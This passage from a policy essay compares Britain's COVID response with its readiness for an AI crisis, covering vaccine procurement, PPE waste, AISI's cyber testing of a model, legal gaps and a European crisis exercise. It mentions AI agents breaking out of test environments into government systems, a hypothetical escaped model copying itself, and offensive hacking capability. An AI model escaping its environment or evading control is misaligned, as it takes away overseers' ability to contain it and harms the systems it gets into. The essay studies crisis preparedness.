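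Governments also failed at different things. Australia kept the virus out in 2020 but was then among the slowest rich countries to vaccinate, while Britain let the virus in but vaccinated before any other European country. These differences fit Blair's view better than Patel's, because they suggest that governments could have learned from one another. Each country's government got something badly wrong, which could be read as support for Patel, but if the fault lay in government itself, it is hard to see why each succeeded where the other failed.

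Some of the failures were shared, however, and Patel asked Blair why. Part of Blair's answer was that governments "weren't sure where to go for advice". That doesn't match Hallett's finding that Britain's scientific advisers gave high-quality advice very quickly, although ministers had not made their aims clear to them. The more serious trouble had started years before. BBC News' *UK 'failed citizens' with flawed pandemic plans* reports that Hallett criticised scientists for "groupthink" and ministers for doing too little to challenge them. Experts in different countries read the same research and go to the same conferences, so they can easily share a blind spot. AI experts might well share one too, including those who work for companies.

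### Who paid for the vaccines

Blair's best example of private success is the COVID vaccines. A new vaccine normally takes ten to twenty years to develop, but within a year of its first COVID case Britain had authorised three, including one from Oxford University and the company AstraZeneca. Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* cites an estimate that vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives in England and over 25,000 in Scotland by March 2023.

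Companies manufactured these vaccines and ran many of the trials, but they relied on decades of research, much of it publicly funded. The British government also set up a Vaccine Taskforce, which was a temporary unit inside the business department, according to evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). Its first head, Kate Bingham, was a venture capitalist who had spent her career investing in new drugs. In 2020 the taskforce reserved doses of seven vaccines, most of them before anyone knew whether they would work.

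Hallett calls this an "at risk" approach. Taxpayers would lose money they had already paid if a vaccine failed, so the manufacturer could build production lines before its trials had finished. The government also agreed to cover companies' legal liability if a vaccine harmed people. Britain's medicines regulator found faster ways to assess vaccines without lowering its safety standards, which is evidence that regulation doesn't always slow innovation. The National Health Service then did most of the work of vaccinating people. Starmer (2026), who was prime minister when Hallett reported, credited both the country's life sciences industry and a health system that could reach the whole population.

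The American company Pfizer comes closer to Blair's description. It refused US government money for developing its vaccine, so it took more of the scientific risk itself. But in July 2020, months before the trial results, the United States agreed to pay it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators approved the vaccine. Pfizer could go ahead partly because it knew it would have a buyer if the vaccine was approved.

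Another success cost less and depended even less on the market. The RECOVERY trial, which Oxford University ran in NHS hospitals, showed that dexamethasone, an old anti-inflammatory drug, reduced deaths among seriously ill COVID patients. By March 2021 the drug had saved an estimated 22,000 lives in the UK and a million worldwide. No company stood to make much money from testing a cheap drug that rivals could also sell.

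Blair was right that private companies were essential to the vaccines, but the phrase "run with it" is misleading, because governments decided what they wanted, paid in advance and accepted that some of the money would be wasted.

### Masks, gowns and a faulty laboratory

The same British government also turned to private companies that year for masks, gowns and other protective equipment. It spent about £15 billion and wasted almost £10 billion of it, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 'In Brief' summary* (2026). Hallett found that too few officials knew how to buy medical equipment in an emergency. Officials also lacked good data on what hospitals had and were using, and they relied too heavily on suppliers in China.

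Officials also set up a High Priority Lane, which tended to favour suppliers with government connections. Hallett called it misguided and unfair, but in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE* (2026) she reported no evidence of cronyism or corruption in the final contracting decisions. Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 5 report* recounts that the families' barrister, Pete Weatherby, told the inquiry no other country had such a lane. If he is right, the lane was another failure particular to the UK.

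The comparison with vaccines is the most useful evidence on Patel's question. The government relied on private companies for both vaccines and masks, so that reliance can't explain why the vaccine effort went well and the mask effort went badly. An important difference was that the Vaccine Taskforce included people who could judge what the companies were offering. Its job was also easier in some ways. It dealt with a few established manufacturers, and a regulator would test every product, whereas the mask buyers faced thousands of offers from strangers while the whole world was bidding for the same goods. But the mask buyers would still have done better with more expertise and a plan.

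Private firms can also fail in ways that only an outside check will catch. In the autumn of 2021 a company laboratory told tens of thousands of people who probably had COVID that they did not. The UK Health Security Agency's *Serious Untoward Incident investigation into misreporting of PCR test results* names the company as Immensa Health Clinic. NHS Test and Trace, the public body responsible for testing, had a team of scientists to audit laboratories, but the errors continued for weeks. A government that hires a company because it lacks the expertise to do the work may also be unable to tell when the company is doing it badly.

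### From a virus to an escaped AI

How much of this applies to AI depends on which of Patel's two examples comes true. If someone uses AI to make a bioweapon, the government will face an epidemic, and almost all of the COVID record will be relevant. Officials will need tests, protective equipment and vaccines, and will have to decide whether to lock down. The disease may have been designed to be worse than COVID.

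An escaped AI would be a harder technical problem than COVID, as Patel says, but the response might be much simpler to organise. Controlling COVID meant changing the behaviour of tens of millions of people and supplying every hospital and care home, whereas containing an escaped model might take a few hundred engineers and the cooperation of the companies that own the large data centres. Much of what went wrong in 2020 was logistics, and a government that can't distribute masks might still be able to coordinate a dozen companies. However, software can copy itself in minutes, so a lost week would do far more harm than it did in March 2020.

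Britain held a pandemic exercise in 2016 that identified social care as a particular concern, but officials had not finished acting on its recommendations when COVID arrived, according to *No Protective Ring Around the Care Homes* (The System on Trial, 2026). More than 43,000 people then died with the virus in care homes. An AI exercise would likewise do little to prepare a government that did not act on its findings.

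The biggest difference from an AI crisis is that the companies selling COVID vaccines had not made the virus. Pfizer and AstraZeneca had every reason to want the government to know how dangerous it was. An AI company whose model has escaped may know more about the model than anyone else, but concern about customers, investors and possibly a criminal investigation could tempt it to call the incident minor for another day or two while its engineers try to fix the problem. This is a serious difficulty for Patel's suggestion that the private sector might take the lead and for Blair's plan to rely on developers for the facts.

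The company might also be honestly mistaken. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), doubts that present methods of assessing risk are good enough to detect when things start to go wrong. He also thinks security at the leading laboratories is too weak to stop someone from stealing a very powerful model.

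A partial remedy may be to follow the Vaccine Taskforce's example. Besides hiring its own experts, as Blair and Hague proposed in 2023, a government could pay several firms in advance to develop tools for tracing and containing escaped models, knowing that some would fail. There is little commercial demand for such tools, so the government would have to buy them, as it did the vaccines.

A government could also ask a rival company for a second opinion. The rival might exaggerate the danger to harm a competitor, but its engineers would at least understand the technology. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observes that the leading American companies have stayed within a few months of one another, but warns that one could pull ahead and gain unprecedented power if AI begins to speed up AI research. A government that relied on that company for its facts would then have no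 comparable rival to consult.

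## Could governments handle an AI crisis? The evidence since 2024

No crisis on the scale Patel described has happened since the interview. The closest events were incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of test environments and got into government systems. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that such incidents had damaged trust in AI, but no cabinet had to contain a disaster within days. The evidence on Blair's "definitely not" therefore comes from tests, a rehearsal and smaller shocks, most of them in Britain.

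### What officials can find out

Policy makers and change makers were already talking to each other more than Blair suggested. When he said that leaders "wouldn't know where to begin", the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), was an obvious place for a British prime minister to start. Rishi Sunak's government had founded it in 2023, and its staff had been measuring how well AI models could hack since that year. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, developers had also agreed to give governments access to new models before release.

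However, the agreement was voluntary, and MPs doubted that every company was keeping to it. In May 2024, a month before the interview, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access and publish the developer's reasons. Blair was somewhat too sweeping about what the British state knew in 2024. A prime minister could have phoned people who understood frontier models, though they might not have seen the model causing the trouble.

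By 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) knew much more. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and AISI tested it before its release. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden item. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

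Those challenges test one skill at a time, so AISI had also built a simulated attack on a company's network, called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos finished in three of its ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

AISI cautioned that the simulated network had no defenders and that Mythos was not penalised for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against strong defences. In another simulation, of a network with industrial equipment, Mythos got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test showed little about whether it could attack the machinery. Ministers need this kind of advice in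 a crisis, including what the advisers don't know.

AISI has found forecasting harder. In November 2025 it estimated that the cyber capabilities of AI models were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The first rate implies nearly threefold growth in a year, and the second nearly sixfold. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A department that planned its defences around the November estimate would have been badly behind by spring.

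At the end of November 2026, AISI's directors sent a much broader warning to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote that companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. They believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they were "highly uncertain". They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

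Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the day after he received it. That was quick by the standards of early 2020, and it shows that a British prime minister now hears about AI dangers from the government's own experts. But those experts told him that nobody yet had a dependable way to control the models that worried them.

### Mythos and the British banks

AISI's early access did not help everyone who needed to prepare. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected organisations, including the American bank JPMorgan. Other banks wanted it so they could find and fix their security flaws before attackers had something similar.

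On 22 April a group convened by the Bank of England said that the financial sector was "prepared" for the risks from such models, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). Five weeks later British banks still did not have access to Mythos. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said that Anthropic was willing to share it but that the matter was "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration", according to Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* (2026). The banks may have been prepared, but they could not use the model to check their systems.

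The delay continued into the summer. In mid-July, Seers reported in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that only a few banks in Britain had access, mainly the British operations of American lenders, and that the large British banks had no date for getting it. The US administration had strictly limited who could use the model. At the end of June, Anthropic said it had permission to release Mythos to trusted American organisations, and by mid-July it had begun to supply some organisations abroad.

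The American government, unlike Britain's, could evidently influence who got a dangerous model. It used that influence in a way that left an ally's banks waiting for a defensive tool. This is a problem for Blair's division of labour between developers and politicians, because the developer was ready to help but the decision lay with Washington rather than with Britain's politicians. It is equally a problem for anyone who hopes that private firms will solve an AI crisis by themselves, since Anthropic was not free to send the model to the people who wanted it.

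Harriet Rees, a bank executive whom the finance ministry had appointed as an adviser on AI, concluded that Britain should build its own AI and also deal with companies in countries such as France and China. "We don't have two years here," she told Seers. Building a frontier model from scratch would probably take at least that long.

### Ten gaps in the law

Britain's weakest point is its limited power to compel AI companies to act. AISI is a research body, not a regulator, so it depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's AI safety arrangements, three of which would matter within hours if a model escaped. No law requires the developer to report the incident, AISI has no legal right to examine the model, and ministers have no power to restrict or halt its deployment.

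Other gaps would make such an emergency more likely. The government has not defined which harms are unacceptable, and developers do not have to show evidence of safety before a release or let anyone independently verify their claims. Controls on training models and using them inside the company are insufficient, even though a model could escape at that stage, before the public has heard of it. The committee also wanted stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, including those of open-weight models, which developers cannot recall because anyone can download and run them. The last two gaps are in compensation for people harmed by AI and protection for whistleblowers, who may be the first to tell the government that something has gone wrong.

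In September 2025, before MPs noticed the problem, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had warned that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises the think tank's proposals for a new law. AI companies would have to report serious incidents. In an emergency, the government could demand information from them, direct what they did and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Ministers and companies would regularly rehearse their response, since a response nobody has practised is likely to be slow.

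Ministers do have a general power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make temporary regulations in a serious emergency, and they might use it to order a British data centre to shut down. But they would have to draft the regulations during the crisis, and they did not use the Act even for COVID. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, as the committee acknowledged, so a British order would have little effect on them, and even a perfect British law would leave much of an international crisis outside Britain's control.

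With emergency powers, an official who misreads a harmless fault could shut down a service that hospitals rely on, and a government could use a vague definition of "emergency" to punish a company it disliked. These risks are good reasons to limit how long an order lasts and to make ministers justify it to Parliament. They are weaker reasons to have no emergency powers at all, because a government without them would be tempted to improvise. AISI could advise and leave the order to a minister, so it would not have to become a regulator and risk losing companies' trust.

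The government has been slow to choose between interventions, and has what Blair would call an ambition rather than a policy. In September 2026 the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told the committee's chair that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

Burnham went further on 30 November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called for an international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check how they managed risks. For the time being, though, he was only asking the companies to be open. His government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services and data centres to report serious attacks on them within 24 hours, but it would not require an AI developer to disclose that a model had escaped.

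### A rehearsal with an invented model

The best evidence on how officials would make decisions comes from three table-top exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercises, which the research organisation RAND Europe developed with AISI and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. In each session, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members. In the first of two rounds, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for cyberattacks on a huge scale. The government the officials were playing had given FlowGPT's developer public money and political support.

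In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safety restrictions. In the first round, officials could at least put pressure on FlowGPT's developer. That was no longer enough, because criminals who lost access to FlowGPT could run the new model on their own machines.

The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis or a routine operational problem, because nobody had set a threshold in advance. They could not evaluate FlowGPT independently, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them. They also did not know which of their essential systems were most exposed, which made it hard to decide what to protect first.

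Some of the disputes were about politics as much as information. Acting against FlowGPT meant damaging an asset the government had paid for and admitting that it had backed the wrong company. Officials also argued over whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. Patel had asked Blair a similar question about China, and senior European officials had no ready answer two years later.

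This strongly supports Blair's "definitely not", with some reservations. Only about 45 to 60 people took part, and none of them played under the pressure of a real disaster. The researchers also wrote some of the difficulties into the scenario, such as the lack of any trustworthy way to test the model. A British cabinet might have done better on that point because it could have asked AISI.

The exercises also support Blair's belief that governments can learn. The participants asked for agreed thresholds, a review of cyber defences, their own technical experts and better ways to communicate with developers. A competent government could arrange most of this within a year or two. The participants also found that specific instructions for the organisations at greatest risk were more useful than a general warning to the public, a lesson governments could easily apply.

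Preparation would do less to resolve the conflict of interest. After the trouble over Mythos, Britain's finance minister, Rachel Reeves, promised a plan for "AI sovereignty, backing British companies to compete and win". A state-backed British AI company might spare Britain another wait for Washington's permission, but it would put ministers in the same position as the officials who had backed FlowGPT. Ministers would need someone outside the department that funded the company to judge how dangerous its model was.

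### The attack on the benefits system

A cyberattack in November 2026 tested the British government's ability to carry out decisions. On 26 November, the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, took its online services down after a cyber incident. Two days later it confirmed that the attack was deliberate, according to ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026). By 3 December people could access their accounts for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, but Peters (2026), in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption*, reported that access might be intermittent at first.

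Officials did the most important things well. They quickly shut the services as a precaution, and pensions and benefits continued to arrive. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that the department had found no evidence that anyone had taken personal data, although some of the affected systems held it. A benefits system that can keep paying people while its website is down has the kind of resilience a country would need in a worse crisis.

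The role of AI is less certain. Burnham told MPs that the government was confirming an AI-enabled attack, but the evidence he gave was its "speed and nature", and his office was more cautious. As of 1 December, the government had not said whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. Even so, the attack fitted a wider pattern. Burnham said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, according to a transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* by Byrne (2026). Victims may have become quicker to suspect AI, which could explain some of that rise, but probably not all of it.

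The centre had also said that the attacks it was seeing exploited familiar weaknesses, so basic precautions could do much to protect organisations. The British government had neglected such precautions itself. In January it admitted that its approach to cyber security had failed over many years, and that it could not meet its target of protecting all public bodies from known weaknesses by 2030. It then repeatedly postponed a plan to protect the wider economy, which officials now intend to publish on 9 December. After the attack, Burnham ordered an investigation and a rapid review of every department's defences. The new Bill would not yet cover government services, and ministers have promised only to review whether it should.

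This looks more like the inertia Blair described than like ignorance. Officials had recorded in writing that they knew about the problem. The case was also easy in one respect, because the computers they had to switch off were their own. With an escaped AI, they might have to persuade or force someone else to do it, possibly in another country, which again raises the problem of missing legal powers.

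### A committee at the centre, and a harder job

On the day he read out AISI's letter, Burnham announced a new AI Cabinet Committee, a group of ministers he would chair. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), had complained that many regulators dealt with parts of AI but no single body coordinated them. The prime minister can settle a dispute between a ministry that wants a data centre switched off and one whose hospitals use it. Blair and Hague had left the prime minister out of their list for wargames in 2023, and the new committee could correct that omission if it rehearses.

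It is only days old, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. It is meant to pursue AI's opportunities as well as manage AI safely, and the opportunities could easily take up most of its meetings. A fair early test would be whether it has decided by mid-2027 who may order a model's shutdown and on what evidence.

Blair complained that the people who govern and the people who build technology hardly speak, but that is out of date, at least at the top. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before he appeared in front of MPs, and said some people in the industry had told him that governments needed to intervene. Getting developers to disclose things they would rather keep private is harder. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind the ten gaps, asked whether the companies would really accept Burnham's principles, since Anthropic had recently redacted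 much of an outside evaluator's evidence.

In the Labour Party's argument over Blair's essay of May 2026, each potential leader fitted AI into a larger political story. The journalist Rowland Manthorpe, in *Westminster is asking the wrong question about AI*, thinks politicians have missed a more basic problem, which is that AI will begin by making it harder to govern at all. He argues that political projects already collapse when they meet the British state, and that AI will add to the pressure on it.

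His most original example is a flood of paperwork. Many public services cope only because applying, appealing and complaining are so tedious that many people give up. If an AI agent can write a planning objection or a benefits appeal in a minute, far fewer will. Manthorpe quotes Tom Loosemore, who helped to set up the government's website, as saying that governments are not "remotely ready" for the demand. Manthorpe also mentions crime, which AI could make easier to commit. Serious cybercrime already cost Britain an estimated £14.7 billion a year, about half a per cent of its national income.

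Departments can use AI too, and could use it to sort the appeals that citizens draft with it. But citizens can start using a new model the day it comes out, whereas a department may need years to buy and test a system, and the law may still require a person to decide the case. Manthorpe offers his examples as questions more than forecasts, and he doesn't estimate how large the flood would be. If he is even partly right, though, Blair's hope that governments will become more capable as AI improves is too simple. Governments would have to improve quickly just to stay as capable as they were in 2024, and ministers would face a sudden crisis while already busy with several slower ones.

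### Whether coordination has to wait for a disaster

Britain can do little alone about a model that escapes abroad, so much depends on whether governments can act together. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI crisis. The United States has no incentive to accept treaty limits on an industry it can regulate at home if it wants to. China cannot accept a treaty that lets outsiders inspect its companies' models and training. They think better summits won't change either position, but a disaster might, by making the harm from doing nothing impossible to ignore.

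They point to Chernobyl, which led to international rules on nuclear safety, and to the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to stricter rules for banks. They do not welcome such a crisis or expect it to produce good rules automatically, and they treat the disjointed response to COVID as a warning. They found that crises led to better results where institutions and expertise already existed. They therefore want governments to draft agreements in advance, agree on unacceptable risks, and give bodies like AISI a formal role in responding to emergencies. They also recommend direct lines between rival governments, like those of the Cold War.

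The historical argument is plausible as an account of what happens after a disaster, but Patel was asking about the first days. The first international conventions after Chernobyl, on reporting accidents and helping the countries affected, came five months after the explosion, when the worst of the emergency was over. The danger of war in July 1914 also led some leaders to negotiate only when it was too late, and an escaped AI would leave even less time.

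Burnham is trying to get an agreement without a disaster. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. Britain won't host the leaders' summit until November 2027, and he has conceded that the world can't wait that long to act. The officials in the European exercises would probably agree, since they found international negotiations too slow once their imaginary crisis had begun. In a real crisis, a direct line to Beijing or a short agreement on reporting escaped models would be useful only if it already existed.
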